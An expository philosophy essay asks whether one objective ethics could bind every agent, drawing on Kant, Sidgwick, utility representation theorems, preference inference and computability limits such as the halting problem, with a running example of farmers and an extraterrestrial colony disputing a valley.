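# Can One Objective Ethics Apply to Every Agent? Computability, Comparability and the Impartial Standpoint

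## What it means for one ethics to apply to every agent

A universal objective ethics is one set of moral standards that holds for every agent and does not depend on what any agent values. An agent here is anything that chooses between options based on what it wants or values, such as a person, a fish that swims to where it expects food, or any being elsewhere in the universe that chooses in this way. Several of the best-known moral theories include the claim that such an ethics exists. Critics doubt this claim on three main grounds: that no single framework can represent and compute what all agents value, that nobody can measure one agent's good against another's, and that whoever judges between agents brings in a standpoint of their own. People have meant rather different things by the claim, and the strength of these objections depends on which meaning is intended.

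Most rules apply only to some agents. Michael Smith's 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?* begins with the rules of a club, which apply only to members and vary with what the members want, and moves up through the laws of states to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration applies across all borders, but its content reflects the interests of the states that voted on it in 1948. It also covers only what humans do to other humans, not what they do to dolphins or what an extraterrestrial might do to anyone. A standpoint that applies to every agent cannot be limited to the members of a group, and its content cannot be determined by any group's interests.

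"Objective" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the definition above, it means that the standards are independent of attitudes, so they would hold even if nobody approved of them. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel (1979) uses the word primarily for a way of understanding. A person becomes more objective about something by stepping back from an initial view of it and forming a new conception that includes the old view as one appearance among others. A truth might be independent of everybody's attitudes even if nobody has a method of stepping back far enough to see it, and a very detached judge might still be wrong.

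"Every agent" also needs a qualification. A shark that attacks a swimmer is an agent, but hardly anyone thinks it has broken a moral rule. Smith explains this by arguing that a moral prohibition on harm applies only to agents who can understand that what they are doing harms someone. A young child may meet that condition, and so fall under the prohibition, but be excused because it cannot yet grasp that harming people is wrong. This restriction does not seem to undermine the universal claim, because it depends on what an agent can understand, not on its species or desires. It also limits only who has duties, not whose good counts, so a theory can hold that the shark has no duties but that its pain still matters.

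### One standard, different verdicts

One ethics can apply to every agent without requiring everyone to do the same things. In Smith's example, a ban on harming rules out punching and slashing human beings, because fists and knives damage human bodies. If there are extraterrestrials whose bodies neither can damage, the same ban may permit punching them. Henry Sidgwick (1907) gives a political example in *The Methods of Ethics*. A country's law settles many details of what people owe one another, so good citizens of the United States and of tsarist Russia could reasonably reach very different views of their political duty without either being mistaken.

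In Sidgwick's version of the underlying principle, whatever a person judges right for himself, he implicitly judges right for all similar persons in similar circumstances. If A may treat B in a way that B may not treat A, the reason must be some difference in their natures or situations beyond their being two different individuals. Sidgwick thought this self-evident but admitted that it settles little. Strictly, it only puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats others in a way he would complain of if he were treated that way.

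If every difference between agents' natures counted as relevant, "the same rule for everyone" would become a separate rule for each agent, and the claim to universality would be empty. So a universal ethics needs an account of which differences matter, and that account cannot depend on each agent's opinion.

### Truth, authority and convergence

The claim that one ethics applies to every agent may be about truth, authority or convergence. The truth claim is that the standards hold whatever anyone thinks of them. The authority claim is that they give every agent a reason to comply, including agents who don't want to. The convergence claim is that every agent would accept them after ideal reflection, with full information, no reasoning mistakes and unlimited time. Accepting a standard here means using it to guide one's own choices, not just being able to state it correctly.

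A standard can be true and still lack both authority and convergence. Suppose it is true that causing grievous harm for amusement is wrong, and that a visitor from another planet enjoys causing such harm. The visitor knows exactly what it does to its victims, has weighed its evidence properly, and has no stronger desire that the harm would frustrate. David Hume held that reason sets no limits on what anyone ultimately wants; in a passage that Smith quotes, he denies that it is contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. If Hume was right, the visitor has no reason to stop, so the standard lacks authority. Convergence fails too, because on Hume's view reflection corrects beliefs about how to get what one wants but does not change the wants themselves, so the visitor can reflect for as long as it likes and carry on. The standard remains true, since its truth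 never depended on the visitor. The visitor might even agree that its conduct is wrong, much as an atheist can report accurately what canon law forbids.

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, rules this combination out. For him moral requirements are requirements of reason, so a true prohibition that gave some rational agent no reason to comply would be a contradiction. Smith works out what happens if each side is half right. Suppose that the very concept of a moral prohibition includes a reason for everyone it applies to, as Kant thought, and suppose, with Hume, that there are no such reasons. Then nothing falls under the concept, and there are no moral prohibitions at all. Whether truth and authority can come apart is therefore itself in dispute, and a good deal hangs on it. A philosopher who separates them can give up authority and keep truth; one who ties them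 together loses both at once. (Smith himself sides with Kant, and argues that fully rational agents would all want to help one another and not interfere, which is one of several contested attempts to get ethics out of agency itself.)

Convergence also has a weak version, which follows from truth alone. Sidgwick wrote that if he judges correctly that something ought to be done, all rational beings who judge truly must judge likewise. In the same way, people who judge truly agree about the height of a hill. The substantial claim is that ideal reflection would lead every agent to reach the true judgment and live by it. Sidgwick did not claim this. He wrote that he would not know how to impart the notion of moral obligation to someone who looked inward and really found none.

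### Kant, Sidgwick and the utilitarians

Kant proposes a law for all rational beings. He held that the command not to lie applies to more than human beings, so it must be grounded in the concept of a rational being rather than in human nature. Knowledge of human life is needed only to apply it. Under this law, each agent must act only on a maxim (the principle behind its action) that it could at the same time will as a law for everyone. In one of his examples, a man borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he cannot keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and making them would be pointless, so the man cannot will his maxim as a law for everyone. A perfectly good will would fall under the same law but would not experience it as a command, since it would already want to do what the law requires. After stating the formula, Kant grants that he has not yet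 proved that any such law exists.

Sidgwick started from the good of a single life. A prudent person gives next year no less weight than today merely because it comes later, and combines the goods of different moments into a good on the whole. Sidgwick then applied the same reasoning across individuals. He held that the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, as far as it can. But he also held, in a footnote, that it is no less reasonable for an individual to take his own happiness as his ultimate end. He called this the "Dualism of the Practical Reason". So for Sidgwick the universal principle has authority over every rational being, but it is not the only principle that does, which is a weaker position than Kant's.

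If good means happiness, this principle becomes utilitarian aggregation. An aggregation rule combines the preferences or utilities of many agents into one overall ranking. The classical utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by everyone's total happiness minus their total suffering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, Sidgwick's book was in many ways the culmination of this tradition, which ran from Jeremy Bentham through James and John Stuart Mill. The total includes every being capable of pleasure and pain, and Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out any pleasure of any sentient being.

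### Relativism, subjectivism and error theory

Relativists, subjectivists and error theorists all deny that there is a universal objective ethics, but for different reasons. Relativists hold that moral standards are true only relative to a society or some other framework, so no single set holds for all agents. Subjectivists hold that a moral judgment is a report of the speaker's own attitudes. Error theorists, of whom John Mackie is the best known, agree with universalists that moral judgments purport to state requirements that bind agents regardless of what they want, but hold that no such requirements exist and that the judgments are therefore false.

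Differences in moral opinion alone do not show which of these views is correct. Agents can disagree about a standard that holds for all of them, and some apparent disagreements are one rule applied to different facts, as in the cases of the punch and the two citizens.

Sidgwick's main argument against subjectivism is that if "truth ought to be spoken" meant only "I approve of truth-speaking", then another man's disapproval would make "truth ought not to be spoken" equally correct, and two contradictory sentences would both be true. The obvious reply is that the sentences only look contradictory, as "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry" do when different people say them. Sidgwick anticipated roughly this reply, noting that people who call the air sweet will, if challenged, say only that they like it. He answered that moral approval is different because it comes with the conviction that the conduct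 "cannot, without error, be disapproved by any other mind". If an argument convinces a truthful man that he ought to lie in some odd situation, he may still feel reluctant, but the feeling has a different character because he no longer believes that lying there would be wrong.

He had a similar reply to anyone who identifies duty with public opinion. If society shuns a man for refusing a duel on religious grounds, both he and an onlooker can coherently think he did right. Both replies seem fair as accounts of what people mean when they make moral judgments, but they don't show that those judgments are true. An error theorist can accept both replies and still hold that people are mistaken.

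### What a working framework would have to do

Suppose human farmers and a colony of extraterrestrials both claim a river valley. The farmers want to flood it to grow food. The colony wants it dry, for a purpose with no close parallel in human life. To settle the dispute for both, a framework must do four things.

Applying one ethics to both the farmers and the colony requires representing what each side values in a common form, such as a ranking of the options, though the colony's values may not form a ranking. It also requires comparing those values, since gains and losses can be summed only if the farmers' gain can be judged larger or smaller than the colony's loss. A verdict must then be computable in a finite number of steps, preferably in time for the planting season. Finally, the standpoint behind the verdict needs justification, because neither party sees the valley from the point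 of view of the universe. Nagel warns in his account of objectivity that stepping back does not always produce a better view, and that people sometimes wrongly think it has.

Theories differ in how much of this they need. A utilitarian needs all four. Under Kant's test, an agent must be able to will its own maxim as a law for everyone. This does not require summing welfare across agents, but someone still has to state the maxim correctly and explain why passing the test should matter to the colony. Sidgwick thought comparison was hard to avoid, because anyone who counts truth, beauty or freedom as good in themselves must sometimes weigh them against one another and against pain. He could find no systematic way to do this except by their contribution to happiness, and that was a large part of his case for utilitarianism. But a practical need for a common standard does not show that one exists.

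Failure at one of these tasks can make an ethical standard false, unusable, or usable only by approximation. If there is no fact about whether the farmers gain more than the colony loses, then it is false that the larger total settles what is right in every case, because here there is no larger total. If the fact exists but nobody can discover it, the standard is unusable, at least in this case. It could still be the correct criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, as distinct from a procedure for finding out which act is right. Sidgwick relied on a similar distinction when he allowed that people may promote universal happiness better by not always aiming at it. Unusability also comes in degrees. Writing about ethics in an imperfect world, Sidgwick compared moralists to astronomers, who use approximation to deal with disturbed orbits.

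The remaining possibility is that the verdict is correct and everyone knows it, but the colony has no reason to care. The standard then lacks authority over the colony. This would refute the standard if truth brings authority with it, as some philosophers think, but those who separate the two could accept it as a disappointing fact about the colony's reasons. A defender who claims only truth can therefore concede that no procedure will ever deliver the verdict and that some agents will never have a reason to act on it. Convergence is much easier to refute, because a single agent who reflects ideally and still refuses would be a counterexample.

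## Whether every agent's values can be written in one form

Before anyone can judge between the farmers and the colony, both sets of values have to be in a form that one procedure can handle. Economists usually use numbers. A representation theorem gives the conditions under which numbers assigned to options can reproduce an agent's preferences exactly, with the preferred option always getting the higher number. The agent doesn't need to think in numbers, or to contain any quantity that the numbers measure.

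The basic features are completeness and transitivity. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if an agent that finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. These two features are enough for a utility function to represent the preferences when the options are countable, meaning that someone could number them first, second, third and so on, perhaps without end. If the nth option on the list has a weight of 1/2^n, each option's utility can be defined as the total weight of the options ranked below it. When the agent prefers A to B, transitivity ensures that every option ranked below B is also ranked below A. B itself is ranked below A too, so A has the higher utility. Two equally good options have the same options ranked below them, so their utilities are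 equal.

Some sets of options are too large to list. The water in the valley could stand at any depth between zero and one metre, and no list contains all those depths. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu found the exact condition for a utility function to exist in such cases. As Gorno and Monteiro (2025) restate it in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, complete and transitive preferences have a utility function if and only if the options contain a countable dense subset. Here "dense" means that whenever the agent prefers A to B, some member of the subset ranks between them or ties with one of them. A farmer who always prefers deeper water meets the condition, because a fraction lies between any two depths and the fractions are countable.

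These utilities are ordinal, so only their order carries information. If the farmers rank a full flood above a half flood and a half flood above a dry valley, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent their ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Nobody can tell from either set whether the half flood is nearly as good as the full one. A theory that adds up gains and losses requires utilities that also measure how much better one outcome is than another.

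### Gambles and rescaling

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived more from an agent's preferences by considering how it ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes. The usual modern version of their theorem requires the agent's preferences over gambles to satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise. Continuity means that if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. An agent that satisfies all four axioms has a utility function such that it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

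The farmers' utility function assigns 1 to the full flood and 0 to the dry valley. If they find a half flood for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the full flood and a 30 per cent chance of the dry valley, the half flood gets 0.7. Independence allows each outcome in a more complicated gamble to be replaced with its equivalent gamble of this kind, which leaves a single probability of getting the full flood instead of the dry valley. That probability is the gamble's expected utility, and the farmers prefer gambles with a higher one.

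The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Suppose someone gives the full flood 50 and the dry valley 20 instead. The farmers are still indifferent at 70 per cent, so the half flood must now get 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41. Every new number is 30 times the old one plus 20. In general, two utility functions represent the same preferences over gambles exactly when multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. This kind of rescaling preserves ratios of differences, so on both scales going from dry to half flooded is worth seven-thirds as much to the farmers as going from half to fully flooded. It doesn't preserve the zero point or the size of the unit, which is a problem for anyone trying to add the farmers' numbers to the colony's.

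People do not reliably satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism* cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people consistently violated independence. In a typical violation, people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning cut to a quarter, so by independence the preference should not flip. One could reply that a framework should represent what people would prefer after correcting such mistakes, but someone who values certainty for its own sake might not agree that the pattern is a mistake.

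### Values that one number cannot carry

Suppose the colony ranks plans for the valley by how dry they leave it, and considers quiet only when two plans are exactly equally dry. Dryness and quiet can each take any value from 0 to 1. These preferences are called lexicographic because they work like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. They are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them.

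At any given level of dryness, the colony prefers a plan with full quiet to one with no quiet, so a utility function would have to give the two plans different numbers, with an interval between them. Even the noisiest plan at a higher level of dryness beats the quietest plan at a lower level, so the interval for the higher level lies wholly above the interval for the lower one. Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers), so each level of dryness would have a rational number of its own. But there are uncountably many levels of dryness and only countably many rational numbers, so the function cannot exist. Gorno and Monteiro use the same kind of example to show that completeness and transitivity are not sufficient for a utility function to exist.

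This is a counterexample to the idea that one number per option can always capture what an agent values. It isn't especially unusual, since someone who puts any gain in honesty, however small, above any gain in comfort has values of this kind. But the counterexample needs uncountably many options. If the colony considers only plans that it can describe in finitely many symbols, its options are countable and the weighting method above gives it an ordinal utility function. Even with uncountably many options, ordered lists can represent the colony's values exactly. Each plan becomes a pair of numbers, dryness and then quiet, and the pairs are compared in dictionary order.

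Restricting the options doesn't help a theory that relies on expected utility. Suppose the colony ranks only three plans, from best to worst: fully dry but noisy, wet but quiet, and wet and noisy. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and the worst to be exactly as good to the colony as the wet but quiet plan. But if the colony judges gambles by expected dryness first, any chance of the fully dry plan makes the gamble better than the wet but quiet plan, and the gamble is worse if there is no such chance. So no gamble is equally good, and the colony has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility even over three plans.

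### Agents that leave some options unranked

An agent's preferences may also be incomplete, meaning that it neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. A single utility function cannot represent such preferences, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Gorno and Monteiro note that it is often unreasonable to demand complete preferences in complex and uncertain situations, or when the agent is a firm, a committee or a society. Whether some values are incomparable in themselves is a separate question.

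Economists handle this with a set of functions. Option A counts as at least as good as B only if every function in the set gives A at least as high a number. A farming cooperative might have one function for yield and another for labour, and prefer a plan only when it does no worse on both and better on at least one. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, traces the idea to work by Robert Aumann, Efe Ok and others, and shows that when there are finitely many options, finitely many linear inequalities describe the whole set of admissible functions. Every partial ranking extends to a complete one, but the complete one may, like the colony's, have no utility function, so Aryal's remark that at least one utility function can represent any incomplete preference is too strong.

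A set of functions can represent any transitive preferences exactly, including the colony's lexicographic ones, though the set may be enormous. For each option Z, it includes a function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as Z and 0 to the rest. The exceptions are agents whose preferences are not transitive. A committee, for example, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each member's preferences are transitive. A table of pairwise verdicts would still record what such a group prefers, but it would not identify a best option, so it is of little use to a judge who has to weigh the group's interests against someone else's.

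Some theorists prefer to keep a single function and give up part of the information. A Richter–Peleg representation gives equal numbers to options that the agent finds equally good, and a higher number to an option it prefers over another. But a higher number doesn't always indicate a preference, because options that the agent doesn't rank against each other get numbers too. Gorno and Monteiro proved in 2025 exactly when such a function exists. The preferences must be strongly acyclic, which means that if a chain of "at least as good as" judgements returns to its starting point, every step in it is a tie. Once all the judgements that transitivity implies are added, the preferences must also be separable, which roughly means that countably many ordered layers are enough to separate the options that the agent ranks. If there are only countably many options, strong acyclicity alone is enough.

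The lost information can matter. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, finds B and C equally good, and has no ranking of A and C. Any one-way function must give C the same value as B, and so a lower value than A. A judge who relied on that function would reject C in favour of A for the agent, who has no such preference. Gorno and Monteiro show that when preferences are transitive, for any menu of options, some one-way function gives its highest value to exactly those options that nothing else on the menu beats. But the right function may change with the menu, so a judge who fixed one function in advance and added it to other agents' utilities would sometimes count preferences that nobody has.

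### Choices and what lies behind them

All these results begin with preferences, which decision theorists often understand as dispositions to choose. Cozic and Hill (2015), in *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts*, discuss the further claim that the theorems define notions such as utility. If they did, an agent's choices would determine what it values. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that choices do not determine this. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't a human teller.

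In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, understood as dispositions to act, do not change. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain act would do so, yet he is still disposed to do what keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, because its only input is his preferences. Under a framework that relied on those utilities, he would still count as caring about Adler, although he no longer does.

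Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who calls such a mind impossible is assuming a tight connection between desire and choice, which the theorem does not support. Their evidence against this connection comes from everyday behavior. People who know that cockroaches are harmless leave the room rather than brush one off the desk, and dieters give in to food that they believe is against their interests. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, argues similarly that these theorems do not show that the probabilities constructed from an agent's preferences match how confident the agent really is.

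If utility is defined as whatever number fits an agent's choices, the dieter's utilities include every passing impulse strong enough to move him, and it is no longer clear why satisfying them should matter in an ethical theory. The earlier draft by Meacham and Weisberg describes Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink the single malt whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. Utilities fitted to his behaviour would match those of a puritan who is content not to drink.

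Their argument is about the foundations of decision theory, and it is less of a problem for a universal ethics than for the view they attack. The theorems hold for any ranking with the right structure, including a ranking of what an agent cares about on reflection. A utilitarian who wants to satisfy preferences of that kind can still use the theorems, but has to find some way to learn the ranking other than reading it directly from the agent's behavior.

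### Inferring values from behaviour

How hard it is to infer an agent's values from its behaviour depends on how much one already knows about the agent. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows nothing at the start about how rational the agent is. They divide the agent into a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's competence, biases and errors. They also assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

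Even then, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a possible planner that produces it whatever the rewards are. Suppose the colony diverts every stream away from the valley. It would behave this way if it wanted the valley dry and planned well, if it wanted the valley flooded but reliably chose the worst action for that goal, or if it had no wants and just diverted streams.

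Choosing the simplest account of an agent's behaviour does not settle what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. Once a program contains the agent's full behaviour, it takes very little extra code to add "it wants nothing" or "its reward is 1 for doing whatever it does and 0 for anything else", so these empty accounts are about as simple as any account can be. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes very little extra code, so a sensible account is about as simple as its mirror image, on which the agent wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

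The result assumes a reasonable programming language, in which such operations are short, but there is no agreed account of which languages are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible account is more complex than the empty ones, in which case simplicity would favour the wrong answer. One reason they give is that a full account of a human being would have to include the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate, and explain why the shift seems smaller for wine. The result they have proved is still enough for the objection, because an observer who cannot tell an agent's values from their opposites cannot act on its behalf.

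People often agree when they attribute wants and mistakes to one another. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They compare this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison seems loose, since what an agent wants is itself a fact about the agent. They also cite evidence that the assumptions vary, which is more worrying for a universal ethics. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If human assumptions differ that much, there is little reason to expect any of them to fit the colony.

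Knowing how an agent plans helps, but it does not remove the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that two different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, and that any simple model of how human preferences lead to behaviour will be wrong to some extent. Their companion paper, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), considers agents that do not discount future rewards by a constant proportion per unit of time, as human beings seem not to. The behaviour of such agents generally does not reveal enough about their reward function to work out which course of action would serve it best.

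This result concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour. If some further fact, perhaps about the colony's internal workings, settles what it wants, then an ethics that refers to its wants may be true but unusable by anyone who can only watch. Evidence about those workings might help, although interpreting a physical state as a desire also requires assumptions. The result is more damaging if an agent's values consist only in its behaviour, because there would then be no fact about whether the colony wants the valley dry or flooded, and so nothing for the framework to represent.

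### Whether moral judgement follows rules

Some philosophers also deny that any set of rules could state the ethical standard itself. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person attends to other people's feelings, but must also see when someone's right matters more than the upset that respecting it will cause. McDowell sees no limit to the ways such considerations can combine. He argues that however carefully someone drew up a code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically struck that person as wrong, and not necessarily because they had changed their mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, the forefather of this view is Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part.

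McDowell thinks the reply that the code just needs more exceptions rests on the prejudice that anyone who acts consistently must be following a principle that somebody could formulate. He uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to add 2 but, on reaching 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008. The pupil's earlier answers all fitted the rule "add 2", so correct behaviour up to any point is compatible with going astray later. McDowell concludes that such behaviour never justifies positing an inner mechanism that guarantees the right continuation. This weakens one reason for expecting a moral code to exist, but it doesn't show that no such code exists, since the series of even numbers has a formula whatever goes on in the pupil's head.

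Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, adds that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. Giving someone pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, but hardly when the pleasure is in another person's pain. One can accept this and still think, contrary to McDowell, that morality is codifiable, since a sufficiently complicated rule might specify when pleasure counts in favour of an act and when it counts against it.

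Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from the fact that moral judgements change with descriptive information. Someone who hears that an act broke a promise may judge it wrong, then right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result. They object that particularism cannot explain how people learn to make such judgements. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, a finite mind would have nothing to learn from the examples, and its success with new cases would be inexplicable. They conclude that there must be a pattern, though it may be very complicated.

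A particularist can reply that learners pick up a moral similarity between right acts that no description in non-moral terms captures. This has some force, but it doesn't explain how a finite brain, which presumably responds to descriptive features of its surroundings, tracks the similarity. A better reply may be that, because people make moral mistakes, the argument supports a pattern in their judgements more directly than a pattern in what is right. A pattern also doesn't have to be something anyone could write out as a principle, since most people recognise faces reliably but cannot say how.

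Jackson, Pettit and Smith also have an argument that does not depend on learning. They argue that words apply to things because of how those things are, so acts correctly described as right must all share something in their nature. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, does not find this argument compelling and concludes that particularism remains tenable, even in its strong form, which holds that right acts have no natural feature in common.

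If McDowell is right, a universal ethics could still be true, because he counts virtue as knowledge and holds that the virtuous person gets things right. But nobody could give that ethics to the colony as a set of rules. The colony would have to acquire the virtuous person's sensitivity, which human beings acquire through an upbringing that the colony has not had and perhaps could not have.

Uncodifiability is also compatible with having a utility function. There are countably many finite descriptions but uncountably many ways to rank even a countably infinite set of options, so most rankings have no finite description. A virtuous person's verdicts might therefore form a complete and transitive ranking, with a number for every option, that nobody could write down as a rule. If the argument from learning is sound, it rules this out for any moral concept that finite minds have learned.

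## Moral questions that no procedure can settle, or none can settle in time

Even if the values of the farmers and the colony can be written in a common form, someone still has to work out the verdict. There may be no procedure that answers every question of the relevant kind, or the procedure may take longer than anybody has. Computability theory studies what procedures can do given unlimited time, and complexity theory studies how much time and memory they need.

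A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single procedure answers all of them correctly. Only infinite classes can be undecidable. For any one question, either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct procedure, even if nobody knows which, and for any finite list of questions, some procedure prints the correct answers in order. So no individual moral dilemma is undecidable, and an argument from undecidability has to begin with an infinite range of cases. A universal ethics covers such a range, since it applies to every possible agent in every situation.

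### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, which follows a finite list of instructions with unlimited time and memory. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any procedure that a clerk could follow by rote with pencil and paper. Nobody can prove the thesis, because the everyday idea of a procedure is inexact, but the main alternatives to Turing's definition turned out to be equivalent to it. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that, according to current physics, no physical system can compute anything a Turing machine cannot, though some may be faster. If so, the limits described here apply to any agent with a physical mind, including extraterrestrials far cleverer than humans.

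The halting problem is to tell, given any program and any input, whether the program will finish on that input or run for ever. No procedure does this correctly in every case. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives a short proof, roughly as follows.

Suppose a program H solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly outputs whether that program halts on that input. We could then use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "does not halt", D halts. Now give D its own text as input. If D halts on this input, then H outputs "halts", so D loops forever. If D does not halt, then H outputs "does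 not halt", so D halts. Both cases are contradictory, so D cannot exist. Since we could build D if we had H, H cannot exist either.

Running a program and waiting solves half of the halting problem. If the program halts, we will eventually see it halt, but no amount of waiting can show that a program will run forever.

Most ways of dividing an infinite list of questions into those answered "yes" and those answered "no" are undecidable, meaning that no program computes them. The counting argument that most rankings have no finite description applies here too, because every program has a finite text.

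### Computing an agent's utilities

The results about individual preferences are fairly encouraging. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, consider consumers who rank bundles of goods. The quantities are computable numbers, meaning that a program can calculate them to any desired accuracy. A consumer's preferences are computable if some program confirms that the consumer prefers one bundle to another whenever this is true, though the program may run forever when it is false. They prove that every computable ranking that is complete and transitive has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function represents such a ranking.

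Their proof has to avoid checking whether two bundles are equally good, because no procedure can do this in general. Suppose one plan for the valley has a utility of exactly 0.5, and another has a utility of 0.5 plus a bonus that depends on some program P. The bonus is 1/2^k if P halts at step k, and zero if P never halts. The second utility is computable, because running P for n steps determines it to within 1/2^n. But the two plans are equally good if and only if P never halts, so a procedure that could always detect ties between computable utilities would solve the halting problem.

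This matters little for a theory that maximises total utility, since choosing the wrong one of two almost equal plans loses almost no utility. It is more serious for the colony's lexicographic values, because quiet counts only when two plans tie exactly on dryness. Suppose one plan offers full quiet and a dryness of 0.5, and another offers no quiet and a dryness of 0.5 plus the same bonus. The colony prefers the quiet plan if and only if P never halts, so no program can confirm such preferences whenever they hold. These values are therefore not computable in Richter and Wong's sense. The problem disappears if the colony measures dryness only to the nearest hundredth.

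Lopez-Wild (2024), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, extends the positive result to gambles, including gambles over infinitely many outcomes. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and vary continuously. It also assumes that, for any simple gamble (one with finitely many outcomes and fractional probabilities), a procedure can list the gambles the agent ranks above it and those ranked below it. Under these assumptions, the agent maximises the expected value of a computable utility function.

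The core of the proof is a computable version of the earlier method for measuring the farmers' utilities, with the dry valley at 0 and the full flood at 1. Suppose the farmers prefer a half flood to a 69 per cent chance of the full flood, with the dry valley otherwise, but prefer a 71 per cent chance to the half flood. The half flood then has a utility between 0.69 and 0.71, and finer comparisons can make this interval arbitrarily narrow. The procedure never has to establish that the farmers find two options exactly equally good.

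So an observer with access to an agent's preferences can know that its utilities exist and also calculate them. This doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. Lopez-Wild also leaves open how quickly anyone could do the calculation.

An agent may be able to calculate the utility of every option and still be unable to compute which is best. Richter and Wong cite examples of computable utility functions for which no computable bundle within the consumer's budget is best. They prove that this cannot happen if the function is quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. That condition seems natural for food and clothing but less so for the valley, because a half-flooded valley might be useless to both the farmers and the colony, and so worse overall than either a full flood or no flood.

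The positive results also depend on their exact assumptions. Debreu's theorem gives the condition for a utility function to exist, but it can fail when everything must be computable. Bridges and Richman (1991) constructed such a case in *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* ("recursive" is an older word for "computable"). Separately, some rules for combining many agents' rankings are not computable.

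### A trolley, a drone and a program that may never stop

Even if everyone's utilities are computable, the right choice may depend on another fact that no procedure can reliably discover. In an example from Englert and colleagues, a railway is about to install an automatic switch, and the engineer who wrote its software has a criminal past. She hands over the full source code, which may be harmless or may contain an instruction that, on a certain date or after certain signals, sends a trolley onto a track where people are working. A robot guard must keep her in custody if the software could ever do this and release her if it could not. Exactly one choice is right, the guard has all the information, and chance plays no part.

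The proof that no program can always choose correctly constructs switch software around any program B and any input y. Given a string of n signals, the software runs B on y for n steps. If B halts within those steps, the software executes the harmful instruction, and otherwise it stops without doing anything. Some string of signals therefore triggers the harm if and only if B halts on y, so a guard that could always tell harmful software from harmless software could solve the halting problem. The engineer's truthful promise that her code has no endless loops doesn't help, because this software always finishes, in a time roughly proportional to the number of signals.

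The guard can try every string of signals in turn, so it will eventually expose any harmful software. If the software is harmless, the guard will go on trying strings forever, so an innocent engineer will never get out. Setting a deadline would free her, but it would also free some engineers whose software does harm only after a very long string of signals.

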